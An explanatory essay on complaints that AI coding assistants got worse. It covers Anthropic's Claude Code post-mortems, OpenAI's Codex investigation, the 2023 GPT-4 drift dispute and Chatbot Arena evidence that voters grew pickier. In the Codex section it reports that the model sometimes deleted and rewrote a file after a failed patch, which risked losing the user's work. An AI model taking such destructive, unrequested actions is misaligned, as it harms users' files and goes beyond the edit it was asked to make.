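That 3% is the least well-supported number in either post-mortem. It comes from one of several evaluations, and Anthropic gives no margin of error. If a model solves 80% of tasks, the difference between two runs of 500 independent tasks has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so a three-point drop could easily be chance. Each run would need about 1,400 tasks for such a drop to reach two standard errors. This much random variation also helps explain how the earlier tests could have missed a real effect. Removing the line was sensible whether or not the drop was real, because it was easy to remove and users were complaining.

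### Why the tests missed these changes too

The caching bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and staff who used the product every day. It appeared only after a conversation had been idle for an hour, and few tests wait that long. Many of Anthropic's staff also used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning. The second happened to suppress the bug in most terminal sessions, so engineers didn't see it even when they tried the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

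Afterwards, Anthropic had Claude review the faulty code changes. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code from other repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but this test was easier than the original one because the engineers already knew which changes to give Claude.

As in 2025, the overlap between problems caused confusion. Between March 26 and April 7, a user could have an assistant that reasoned less, one that lost its earlier reasoning, or both, depending on the effort setting and whether the user had left the conversation idle. Someone who raised the effort to high and then returned to an old conversation would still have had poor results, and might reasonably have concluded that the effort setting was unrelated.

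### What users thought was happening

Users were right in their main claim that Claude's output had become worse in both years, at least for many of them. People also judge unchanged models more harshly over time, so a company with steady test scores could have attributed all the complaints to that.

They were less often right about where the fault lay. Taken literally, "the model got worse" was wrong in both waves. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that all three problems in 2026 were in the harness, not the models, using "harness" broadly enough to include settings and instructions. If "the model" means Claude as customers experience it, nearly everyone who was affected by one of these faults and complained of a decline at the time was right. Nobody has counted the claims, but the misattribution rate for these two waves could be near 100% or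 near zero, depending on which meaning is used.

The most popular theory about motive was that Anthropic was deliberately weakening Claude to save computing power. In September 2025, the blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) pointed out that the decline overlapped with new usage limits, announced for August 28. Its author suspected that Anthropic had either rushed out the limits and broken something, or degraded quality on purpose and lied about it. The author also called Opus 4.1 "awful", saying it had lost track of a 7,000-word document after 2,000 words. Opus 4.1 had been faulty, but by Anthropic's account only from August 25 to 28. Without a date for the document failure, nobody can tell whether the known fault caused it.

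Anthropic wrote in the 2025 post-mortem that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load", and in the 2026 one that it never intentionally degrades its models. Both post-mortems are consistent with these statements if "model" means the trained model. But Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting, which made Claude Code a little less intelligent in exchange for speed and lower token use, and its own tests had already shown the drop in intelligence. A user who said in March that Anthropic had knowingly made the product worse to save tokens was closer to the truth than readers of these denials would assume.

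The theory is also right about the direction of the changes, since most of these faults were side effects of trying to make Claude cheaper or faster to run. In 2025 the corrupted output came from a speed optimization, and the compiler fault was in a shortcut used for speed. In 2026 all three changes were meant to reduce waiting time, token use or both. This is different from throttling customers when demand is high, but it is understandable that people confused the two.

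It is still unclear whether a shortage of computing power caused the 2026 changes. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Nolan (2026) reported outages, tighter limits at peak hours and a memo in which OpenAI's revenue chief said that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity. The memo came from a competitor, so it deserves some suspicion. Anthropic later acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure, especially at peak hours, but insisted that the problems had specific technical causes. Both statements can be true, because a company short of chips has more reason to prefer short answers, and engineers responding to that pressure can still introduce a bug by accident.

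Some users also accused Anthropic of making the changes in secret. This is mostly wrong for the effort setting, since Anthropic listed the change in its public changelog and announced it in a dialog inside the program. Many people still missed it. One wrote that they had learned of the new default only after output quality "nosedived", and that they lost about a day of work as a result. Users of some other versions, including Cowork on the Pro plan, couldn't change the setting at all. The complaint is stronger for the system prompt. One commenter quoted by InfoQ asked Anthropic to at least tell users when it changes.

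### Anthropic's first explanations in 2026

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, made the most detailed case against Claude Code before the post-mortem. Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). From late February into early March, Claude went from reading several files before an edit to editing almost immediately, and it needed more correction. Laurenzo linked this to Claude reasoning less deeply.

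Cherny, who posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that part of the analysis was probably based on a misreading. Since February, Claude Code had hidden its reasoning from the screen and the saved files, so anyone studying those files would see less reasoning even if Claude was reasoning as much as before. This was a fair objection to the measurement of reasoning, but it doesn't affect the finding about edits, because the files still recorded every tool call.

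Cherny also named two real changes: the medium effort default, which he defended as a "sweet spot", and "adaptive thinking", introduced on February 9, which lets the model decide how long to reason. A few hours later he had read five transcripts from one dissatisfied user. All five used high effort, so the new default couldn't be the cause. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as a version number, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning and suggested switching it off. One person reported that this made a huge difference, but another tried it and still got poor results.

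Five transcripts from one unhappy customer can't establish a cause, but adaptive thinking is the best candidate for the decline Laurenzo saw before March 4, the date of the earliest change in Anthropic's post-mortem. Anthropic doesn't list adaptive thinking there or say that it investigated and rejected that explanation.

### Anthropic as its own investigator

By the time the second post-mortem appeared, many users had stopped believing Anthropic. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) described customers who felt "gaslit" because the company had first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some had canceled their subscriptions. One user thanked Anthropic for the post-mortem but said Claude Code had still been barely usable for the past couple of days, after all three fixes.

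Only Anthropic has the routing logs, so nobody outside can check that the share misrouted in the worst hour was 16% and not 30%. The company was also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, and investors would much rather hear that it made mistakes than that it couldn't afford to run the product it sold. Still, both accounts include embarrassing admissions and enough technical detail for employees and outside experts to notice a fabrication. For example, Anthropic gave Google's compiler engineers code that reproduced the 2025 bug. It seems reasonable to believe the six faults were real.

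In 2025 Anthropic wrote that the problems users reported were due to "infrastructure bugs alone", but it can't have known that. It had just explained that it couldn't see many of the conversations, and that the early complaints looked like normal variation, as some of them surely were. When OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its coding assistant Codex that October, it found no single large cause.

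The 2026 account also leaves questions open. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, had complained of sloppy work even with effort set to the maximum. The lower default can't explain that, though the caching bug might. According to InfoQ, users on Reddit found that Claude Code hands some subtasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than they expected, which is visible only in detailed logs. One of them also said that the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic announced their removal. That user wrote a script to counteract them and got better results, which InfoQ takes as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script targeted five failings at once, so the improvement doesn't show that brevity was the one that mattered.

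Outside measurements are inconclusive. As a sign of declining quality, Nolan cites the security company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. That is barely higher than the 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and the 50% for Sonnet 4.5, and these figures compare different models, not the same product before and after a change. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said that his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security issues and completed tasks. That is far more than the 3% Anthropic found for the length limit, but Anthropic published no comparable figure for the effort setting or the caching bug, which lasted much longer and may well have done more damage.

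## Complaints about Codex, October 2025: no single cause

Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, drew similar complaints in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic had just traced Claude's decline to three overlapping faults, and OpenAI looked for comparable faults in Codex. It found several small ones, but none could explain the complaints as a whole.

The complaints grew around September 15, when OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained further on coding. In the forum thread *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one user of the web version wrote that Codex had been outstanding until mid-September, but that about two-thirds of tasks since then had hung or ended with a message that Codex couldn't do them. The user blamed the GPT-5-Codex update and asked OpenAI to restore the late-August version. A later poster suspected that OpenAI had changed the prompts and restricted reasoning to push people toward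 newer models.

The thread mixes different products and symptoms. Some people used Codex on the web and others inside a code editor, and the complaints include both tasks that froze and tasks that produced bad code. One person, for whom Codex worked "insanely well", asked the others which product and model they used, how it failed, how large their project was and how they wrote their prompts, but nobody answered.

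### How OpenAI searched for a cause

OpenAI saw no immediate sign of a problem in its own use of Codex or its main product metrics, but it assigned engineers to the question full-time. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), published on October 31, describes what they did. (Tibo is Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex.)

The team began by improving the reports. The terminal version of Codex already had a feedback command, and in version 0.50 OpenAI let users mark a result as good, bad or a bug and add a comment. Engineers could then trace the conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. A user can't tell that a bad answer came from an older machine, but engineers could notice if many bad answers came from the same group of machines. Good results matter too, because a machine that answers more requests will also collect more complaints. The team was soon sorting through more than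 100 issues a day.

OpenAI also moved all its staff to the setup that customers used, so that they would run into the same faults. It then removed over 60 feature flags, switches that turn a piece of code on or off for some users, and began removing 80 more. Sixty switches allow about a quintillion (10^18) combinations, far too many to test. But if one flag had been making answers worse, removing them all at once would have stopped the complaints without revealing the cause.

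One group of engineers spent Monday to Friday proposing possible causes and testing each until they could reject it or fix the fault. They also trained statistical models to relate hourly user retention (whether people kept using Codex) to the model, software version, operating system, time of day, servers, hardware and subscription type. This can reveal a pattern that no single report would show, but retention is only a rough measure of quality, since people also stop when they finish their work or go to lunch.

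### The faults OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI therefore also tested each type of hardware directly. Some older machines gave slightly worse results, a finding the retention data partly supported, and the company took them out of service. OpenAI doesn't say how much worse they were or how many requests they handled, so outsiders can't estimate how many complaints they caused.

Repeated summarizing probably mattered more. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. In a long session, Codex could summarize its own summaries, losing more detail each time. OpenAI's tests confirmed that results got worse as compactions in a session increased, and a growing share of sessions used compaction. Of the confirmed faults, this is the most likely cause of a gradual decline. OpenAI changed the process to avoid summaries of summaries and added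 a warning about long conversations.

Another fault could destroy files. Codex edits a file by giving a tool called apply_patch a list of lines to remove and add. If the list is wrong, the harness prompts the model to try again. In some reports, the model instead deleted the file and rewrote it. If the user interrupts Codex between those two steps, or the second step fails, the file is lost. OpenAI planned to train future models not to do this and, in the meantime, to limit risky sequences of edits.

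One bug was in OpenAI's constrained sampling, which keeps a model's output in a required format by ruling out tokens that would break it. The bug led to sequences of tokens unlike those the model had learned from, and the model sometimes changed language mid-answer. In one case, an explanation of code switched from English to Korean. The bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions. Claude had also inserted stray foreign words that August, because of a faulty speed optimization, so a tracker that grouped reports by symptom could easily have merged two unrelated bugs.

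Many users also said that tasks took much longer than before, but OpenAI found that its response times had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits, because OpenAI had designed GPT-5-Codex to be persistent. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, published with the model, also describes it as working longer on complex tasks by design. The longer waits were real, but slow servers probably did not cause them.

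### The explanations OpenAI rejected

| Suspected cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt changes over two months | Evaluations on the live system | Did not contribute |
| Web search | Evaluations on the live system | Did not contribute |
| A bad release of the terminal version | Evaluations of versions from 0.40 on | Equal quality, with about 10% fewer tokens after an improvement in 0.45 |
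| The interface between Codex and the model | Review of over 100 code changes, comparison of raw tokens | Two extra newline characters, no effect on performance |
| Errors in setting the working folder | Check of how common they were | No change |
| Long delays for some users | Analysis of response times | Up to about 50 extra milliseconds per request |

The engineers compared the exact tokens that reached the model across several months of versions, and the only difference they report is two line breaks around the list of available tools. This is strong evidence that the interface had not garbled users' requests.

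The evidence on prompts and web search is harder to judge, because OpenAI gives no sample sizes or margins of error. "Did not contribute" may only mean that any effect was too small for the tests to detect.

### Could OpenAI have missed a large fault?

Tibo said the team had "not found a conclusive large issue" behind a consistent decline. He attributed the complaints to a combination of small faults and shifts in behavior.

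The search missed at least one serious fault. On October 1, OpenAI released version 0.43 of the terminal program with a security measure that removed certain settings, including LD_LIBRARY_PATH, before the program started. Other programs use these settings to find shared code, such as libraries for fast matrix arithmetic. Without them, a program that Codex launched might still run, but far more slowly and with no error message.

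A user called johnzfitch traced the problem in January 2026 and describes the search in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. One matrix calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it, and some programs that needed a graphics chip ran 100 to 300 times slower. According to the note to OpenAI's *fix*, the measure could cause significant performance problems, and OpenAI had introduced it as a sensible precaution, not in response to a known security issue.

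The fault was present throughout the October investigation, and OpenAI tested versions from before and after it was introduced. The tests presumably didn't include programs that relied on the missing settings. The fault doesn't overturn Tibo's conclusion, because it can't explain complaints from September and affected only people with particular setups. But in some of the sessions with increasingly long time limits, the model may have been waiting for programs that no longer had access to their libraries. If so, its persistence was a reasonable response to a fault in the harness.

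A bigger gap is that OpenAI reports no test comparing GPT-5-Codex with the older GPT-5, even though the complaints began around GPT-5-Codex's launch. A new model can be better on average but worse at some people's work, such as matching a web page to a design. For those people, "the model got worse" would be true even if the whole system worked correctly. Returning to the August version may have been the right fix for the user who asked for it.

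The feedback data had limits too. The improved command came almost six weeks after the launch, too late to record what went wrong in September. It was also part of the terminal version, while the user who started the forum thread was using the web version.

Some behavior that looks like a fault is intentional. In November, a Hacker News commenter, jumploops, noticed that space in the context window opened up after each message. They built a tool to inspect the requests and found that Codex was dropping the model's earlier reasoning between user messages. Someone at OpenAI replied that this was expected. Anthropic called it a bug when Claude Code repeatedly discarded earlier reasoning, so similar behavior could be classified as "harness fault" for one company and "working as designed" for the other.

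### More users and more complicated setups

More people were using Codex that autumn, and using it more often, which would raise the number of complaints even if quality stayed the same. OpenAI gave no figures for the period, but later growth shows how large this effect can be. In July 2026 the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), in *OpenAI 一夜重置全员额度，800 万开发者集体「续命」*, reported that weekly users of Codex and the related ChatGPT Work had risen from 1 million to 8 million in five months. If one user in 1,000 complains each week, that growth raises weekly complaints from 1,000 to 8,000. A tracker should therefore divide complaints by users or sessions before treating a rise as evidence of a fault.

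OpenAI also found that users were connecting more outside tools to Codex through MCP, a standard for linking AI systems to tools. Each tool's description takes up room in the context window, and each added tool gives the model another option to choose from. OpenAI recommends simple setups because they did better in its tests.

Average results can fall this way even if nothing in Codex changes. Suppose Codex succeeds on 85% of tasks in simple setups and 70% in complicated ones. If the share of tasks in complicated setups rises from 20% to 50%, the overall success rate drops from 82% to 77.5%. OpenAI didn't publish the numbers needed to tell whether the real effect was this large. Blaming customers' setups is also convenient for a company, though OpenAI had admitted several faults of its own.

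A user's setup can become more complicated without the user deliberately changing anything. In *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, a forum thread from June 2026, one user suggested that Codex writes wordy documentation into a project and later has to read it, which leaves less room for the task. The same user reported that Codex worked perfectly in newer, smaller projects. This is one person's impression, but anyone could test it by running the same task with and without the added documents.

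### Later complaints and findings

Complaints continued in 2026, and some of the users' guesses were right. In *Ask HN* (2026), a question on Hacker News, a paying customer reported that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different one afternoon in February. The customer turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of the newer GPT-5.3-Codex. The likely reason was an automated check for suspicious cybersecurity activity. OpenAI had warned in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that such checks might affect developers doing security work. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quotes OpenAI's plan to notify people when it rerouted their requests.

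Codex kept putting the word "goblin" into code comments and variable names, and in April OpenAI traced the habit to the model itself. According to *The Goblin Incident* (2026), OpenAI found that mistakes in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for preferred answers, had affected every model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5.

OpenAI was much less open about a decline in May. On May 15 Tibo wrote that the team was investigating reports about GPT-5.5, and the next day that it had fixed two issues that "could explain" about 48 hours of worse performance in Codex. Editor J notes in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that OpenAI published no post-mortem and never described the two issues. Editor J infers that they were in the product around the model, but this can't be determined from what Tibo wrote.

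Other reports from that period contradict each other. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, one user went back to GPT-5.4 and found that it worked fine. In *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches* (2026), another had trouble with GPT-5.4 and found that GPT-5.5 fixed the problem. Both may have been right about their own projects, but chance could also produce this pattern, because people switch models after a run of bad results. In the earlier example of an unchanged assistant, 6% of users were unlucky. If they all switched to an equally good model, about 94% of them would have a better week.

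The most detailed complaint came in late June, when the user vguptaa45 reported in *GPT-5.5 Codex reasoning-token clustering* that GPT-5.5 often stopped reasoning after exactly 516 tokens. *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) gives the rate as 44.0% for GPT-5.5 and 0.34% for GPT-5.2. But vguptaa45 found 3,363 such cases among 390,195 responses, so the 44% must describe a group of at most about 7,600 responses. Another user ran one hard problem ten times. The four attempts that stopped at 516 tokens were all wrong, and the six that used between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens were all correct. If length and correctness were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 210 chance that the four wrong answers were the four short attempts.

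The three common stopping points, 516, 1,034 and 1,552 tokens, are spaced 518 apart, which also suggests a mechanism rather than chance. The mechanism could be a limit in OpenAI's software or a pattern the model learned in training. vguptaa45 didn't claim to have proved hidden truncation, and OpenAI had published no conclusion by July 9.

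## When the model stays the same and the judges change

Complaints about an AI system can also increase because people expect more of it. In July 2023, after weeks of complaints that GPT-4 had got worse, OpenAI's Peter Welinder denied that the company had made it dumber. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI*, he guessed that people who used GPT-4 more heavily were noticing flaws they had missed before. Willison (2023) also thought it more likely that the novelty had worn off than that the model had got worse, but criticized OpenAI for changing its models without release notes.

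### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

That same month, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In one test, the June version was much worse at saying whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had declined.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would score perfectly on such a test, and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero, though neither can do the math. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They judged both versions equally bad at the task.

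Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers of their own. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, when it classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite. The two teams chose their composites differently, which probably explains why the 84.0% seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor left out any number with a factor below 30. Chen, Zaharia and Zou picked at random from a range in which about 95% of composites have such a factor. The March version could apparently recognize an easy composite, such as an even number, but not a hard one.

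Both teams noticed that the June version did not follow an instruction to think step by step. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. Asking for the steps had raised accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% in March but made no difference in June.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, which comes from its long and expensive initial training, from its behavior, which companies adjust often and cheaply afterwards. They found that GPT-4's behavior had changed but saw no evidence that it had lost any capability. In slides from that October, they added that users needed slightly different prompts to bring the capability out. Their reading of the paper's first version is fair. The revised test shows that accuracy did drop for anyone who kept using the same prompt, but it can't show whether a better prompt would have restored it.

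The coding test is a clearer case. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave GPT-4 50 easy programming problems and ran its answers unedited. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% with the earlier version to 10% with the June version, mainly because the June version put its code between marks that chat windows use to format code. With the extra text removed, the June version passed 70%, compared with 52% for the earlier one. A developer whose software ran GPT-4's output directly would have been right to report a serious problem, but blaming it on a loss of coding ability would have been a misattribution.

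GPT-4's results on other tasks were mixed. Its score on a medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but on questions that required searching Wikipedia it rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the software could finally read its answers. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse in general.

### Votes on models that didn't change

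The dispute over GPT-4 never tested Welinder's guess, because the March and June versions were different. Testing it requires people to judge the same model repeatedly without knowing which model it is. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, happened to collect such judgments for more than a year.

A visitor to the site writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The visitor learns the models' names only after voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, published in November 2026, analyzed 1,260,967 of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only votes between "frozen" models, which are either dated versions that a company promises not to change or models whose weights anyone can download. It excluded 23 model names, such as gemini-pro, that could refer to different models from month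 to month.

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. That is about ten points in six months, a fast increase given that the average share was 17.1%. Most pairs stayed on the site for only a few months, so the estimate combines many short, overlapping records. However, fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

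Across the whole site, the share hardly moved, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, because harsher voting roughly offset the improvement in the models. A typical model from the end of the period would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from the start.

### How an unchanged answer becomes unacceptable

The study describes a vote with a simple rule:

a voter chooses "both are bad" when max(q_A, q_B) < r

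Here q_A and q_B are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and r is the voter's standard, the lowest quality they will accept. Suppose answer A is worth 62 points out of 100 and answer B is worth 55. A voter with a standard of 60 accepts A and votes for it. If the voter's standard has risen to 65 a year later, neither answer is good enough, and the vote becomes "both are bad", even though the voter still thinks A is better than B.

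The vote can also change while the standard stays at 60. A voter who has learned to check references might find a false one in answer A and now rate the answer 58. The study can't distinguish this from a higher standard, so it describes voters as pickier in both cases.

If voters had become careless, they would have picked the stronger model less often. In 2024 it won 66.5% of the votes that chose a winner, and this share showed no trend. The share was less steady in 2023, falling by as much as nine points in the early months, when there were few votes on a small set of models. The evidence that people kept ranking the models the same way therefore comes mostly from 2024.

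### Harder prompts, new voters and a changing website

Factors other than pickier voters could have caused the rise, so the study repeated the calculation in ways that would reduce or remove each one's effect.

| Possible explanation | Votes compared | Rise per month (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Same pair of models | 1.71 |
| Harder prompts | Adjusted for language, code, math and seven signs of difficulty | 1.63 |
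| Harder prompts | Easy English prompts with a single question | 1.30 |
| New voters | Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| New voters | Same voter and same pair, over a month apart | 2.30 |
| Interface changes | Within periods between major changes | 2.61 |
| Interface changes | Within periods between any changes | 1.03 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |

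A change in prompts is the hardest explanation to rule out. The public records contain labels for each prompt but not its text, and people may have begun asking harder questions in ways that the labels miss. Under a standard assumption, these hidden differences would have to be 36 times as important as the recorded ones to explain the whole rise. But if prompts could explain as much as 10% of the variation in votes, the hidden differences would need to be only 2.7 times as important. The most direct test, on prompts that many people sent, found a similar rise of 1.61 points but had too few votes to rule out a rise of zero.

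New voters could raise the site's average rejection rate even if nobody became harsher. If skeptics who reject 30% of pairs replace enthusiasts who reject 10%, the average triples. The study therefore followed 24,508 voters for at least a month each and found that the same people became harsher. Newcomers also started out harsher the later they joined. The chance that their first vote on a given pair was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points per month. This suggests that their standards came from outside the site, perhaps from using better assistants elsewhere.

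The code for the website's voting page changed 56 times. The share of "both are bad" votes shifted by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, at the eleven largest changes, and by the same amount at 36 comparison dates with no major change. The share rose over time in every version of this test, but the estimated rise ranged from 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, so the figure of 1.71 is only approximate.

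Finally, a company can change how it runs a model without changing the weights, as Anthropic's faults in 2025 showed. Llama 3 70B's answers grew longer by almost 6% a month although its weights were fixed, so either the prompts or how the model was run must have changed. Only eight of the 40 models the study checked passed a strict test for stable answer length. Among the models that passed, the rise was about a third smaller than in the main result, but still clear.

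On August 7, 2024, traffic to the site surged, and "both are bad" votes on frozen pairs jumped by almost nine points. This remains unexplained. Leaving out that last week reduces the main result to 1.56.

### Unchanged models as a check on complaints

A company that tracked each model's rejections separately would have been badly misled. Seventeen of the eighteen frozen models with the most votes appeared to be getting significantly worse. Their average apparent decline was 1.40 points a month.

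The researchers corrected each model's record with votes on other models. For GPT-4's June 2023 version, for example, they would calculate how much harsher votes had become by each month on all the frozen pairs that did not include it, and subtract that amount. This correction reduced the average apparent decline from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three of the eighteen models still had a significant rise in rejections, and one had a significant fall.

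A tracker could do the same with a product that people are complaining about. Suppose users reject 20% of an assistant's answers in January and 27% in June. If they reject 15% of an unchanged reference model's answers in January and 21% in June, six of the seven points probably did not come from a change in the assistant. If the reference is still at 15% in June, the company should start looking for a fault in the assistant. Users must judge both on similar prompts, without knowing which is which.

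This check works even if the cause of the shared change is unclear. If everyone started asking harder questions in March, both models would do worse, and the subtraction would remove most of the effect. So the fall to 0.19 shows that the models shared the change, but doesn't prove that it came from the voters.

A badly chosen reference could also hide a real fault. If the assistant and the reference run on the same faulty servers, both get worse, and the tracker subtracts the fault too. To avoid this, a company could save a set of prompts and answers and ask people to judge them again every month. Saved answers can't get worse, so any change in their ratings must come from the people judging them. The study recommends this as a stricter reference, though it had no such set to test.

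A hosted model may change even if its name doesn't. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to the most likely first tokens of a reply. These probabilities vary even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared each day's average with the next and flagged only jumps far outside the usual range. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights and none in OpenAI's 19 services. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details when asked about suspected changes.

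The method costs about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, and in tests it could detect a single step of additional training. It doesn't reveal what changed or whether the answers got worse, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem for customers with no special access. A tracker that relies on a hosted reference should run a check like this, or download the model and run it on its own machines.

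### From votes to actual complaints

The Arena data end in August 2024, and nobody knows whether standards have kept rising at the same speed. The site's visitors enjoyed comparing AI models, so they may not resemble ordinary customers. The records identify voters by network address, so colleagues in one office can look like one person, and someone who votes both at home and at work can look like two. Some of what looks like one voter changing may be different people using the same connection.

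It is also unclear why people became pickier. Better models may have raised their expectations, but the average quality of models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. Seeing a strong model in one comparison did not make people harsher in the next, so if better models are responsible, the effect builds up slowly.

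The study also can't be used to estimate how many complaints come from rising standards, because rejecting two anonymous answers is different from deciding that a product has declined and posting about it. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) used a language model to classify Reddit posts about AI companies' models. The share of negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while the share about Anthropic fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025. If rising standards were the main influence on complaints, both companies should have seen an increase. A general rise in standards alone can't explain the gap. Anthropic's products may have improved faster than people's expectations, or different people may have started posting.

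Product launches also moved opinion quickly. The negative share rose by 10.3 points around the release of GPT-5 and fell by 10.5 around Claude 4. Claude 4.1 was the only Claude release with an unfavorable shift, and it came out in August 2025, when Anthropic's servers were faulty.

Studies that sort complaints by subject can't supply the missing share either. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots and found that the most mentioned problem was unreliable performance. The study categorized the problems users reported but didn't check their causes.

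Some users complain that Google's Gemini has got worse, which nobody outside the company can easily check. In November 2026, *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reported a poll of Android Authority's readers with more than 1,200 votes. Over 60% said that Gemini had got worse in recent months, just under 20% said it hadn't, and 14.6% weren't sure. One reader estimated that answers had become about five times less comprehensive, and blamed Google for using less computing power.

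The poll had no unchanged model for comparison, and people who think Gemini has declined were probably more likely to vote. Another reader last thought Gemini was good in December 2025. Anyone with a chat history from that month could resend the prompts and ask a friend to choose between the old and new answers without seeing the dates. If the friend usually prefers the old ones, Gemini has probably got worse at those tasks, even if people's standards have also changed.

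## Model or surrounding software: reports from Microsoft and four agent projects

People who can read the logs seldom investigate complaints on forums, so the cause is rarely established. Cloud companies do investigate their own incidents. At Microsoft, an incident is an internal ticket for a failure or slowdown in one of its services. A customer, an engineer or a monitoring program can raise one, and engineers then record what they found.

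*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers these tickets for Microsoft's generative AI services, such as the one that sells access to OpenAI's models. The researchers collected hundreds of thousands of tickets from June 2020 to February 2024, and the same number from Microsoft's other cloud services. Many of the researchers worked at Microsoft, and company policy kept them from publishing the counts, so most results are percentages.

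### Detection, false alarms and reassignment

| | AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |

People detected a much larger share of the incidents in AI services. Nearly half of these services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service. Monitors can easily count failed requests, but they can't easily detect a nonsense answer that arrives on time and without an error code. Users often reported these answers.

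The 11.0% describes the monitors, not the rate of user error. One monitor raises a high-severity ticket when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. If engineers lower that threshold, the monitor will catch more real faults and more harmless blips. In the AI services, people's reports were more reliable than the monitors'.

Even the 6.6% isn't an error rate for users alone, because "people" includes Microsoft's own engineers. It also excludes reports of real failures that blamed the wrong cause. It is far below the 22% of Eclipse bug reports that developers found invalid, but customer support presumably answers many mistaken complaints before they become incidents.

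Reassignment is a closer measure of wrong guesses about the layer, since a ticket usually goes to the wrong team because somebody misjudged where the fault was. Of the AI incidents that people detected, 14.3% were reassigned, although the paper says that many AI incidents needed it. The share was 9.3% for incidents that monitors detected, about five percentage points lower. Monitors have an advantage because they put the name of the failing service in the ticket's title.

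Neither figure measures how often faults were misattributed. Microsoft moved some tickets because the repair needed a second team, and where someone did misjudge the fault, it may have been the person who routed the ticket rather than the person who reported it. A ticket can also reach the right team with the wrong explanation.

### What caused the serious incidents

To study causes, Chen, Yan and colleagues kept only high-severity incidents with a detailed analysis and left out the false alarms. They sorted each incident into one of five categories.

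| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Faulty chips produce gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers run too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code | 21.5% | A fine-tuning service accepts a badly formatted dataset |
| Customer's usage | 14.1% | A customer's inefficient queries overload the processors |
| Operator error | 12.7% | Staff use expired credentials |

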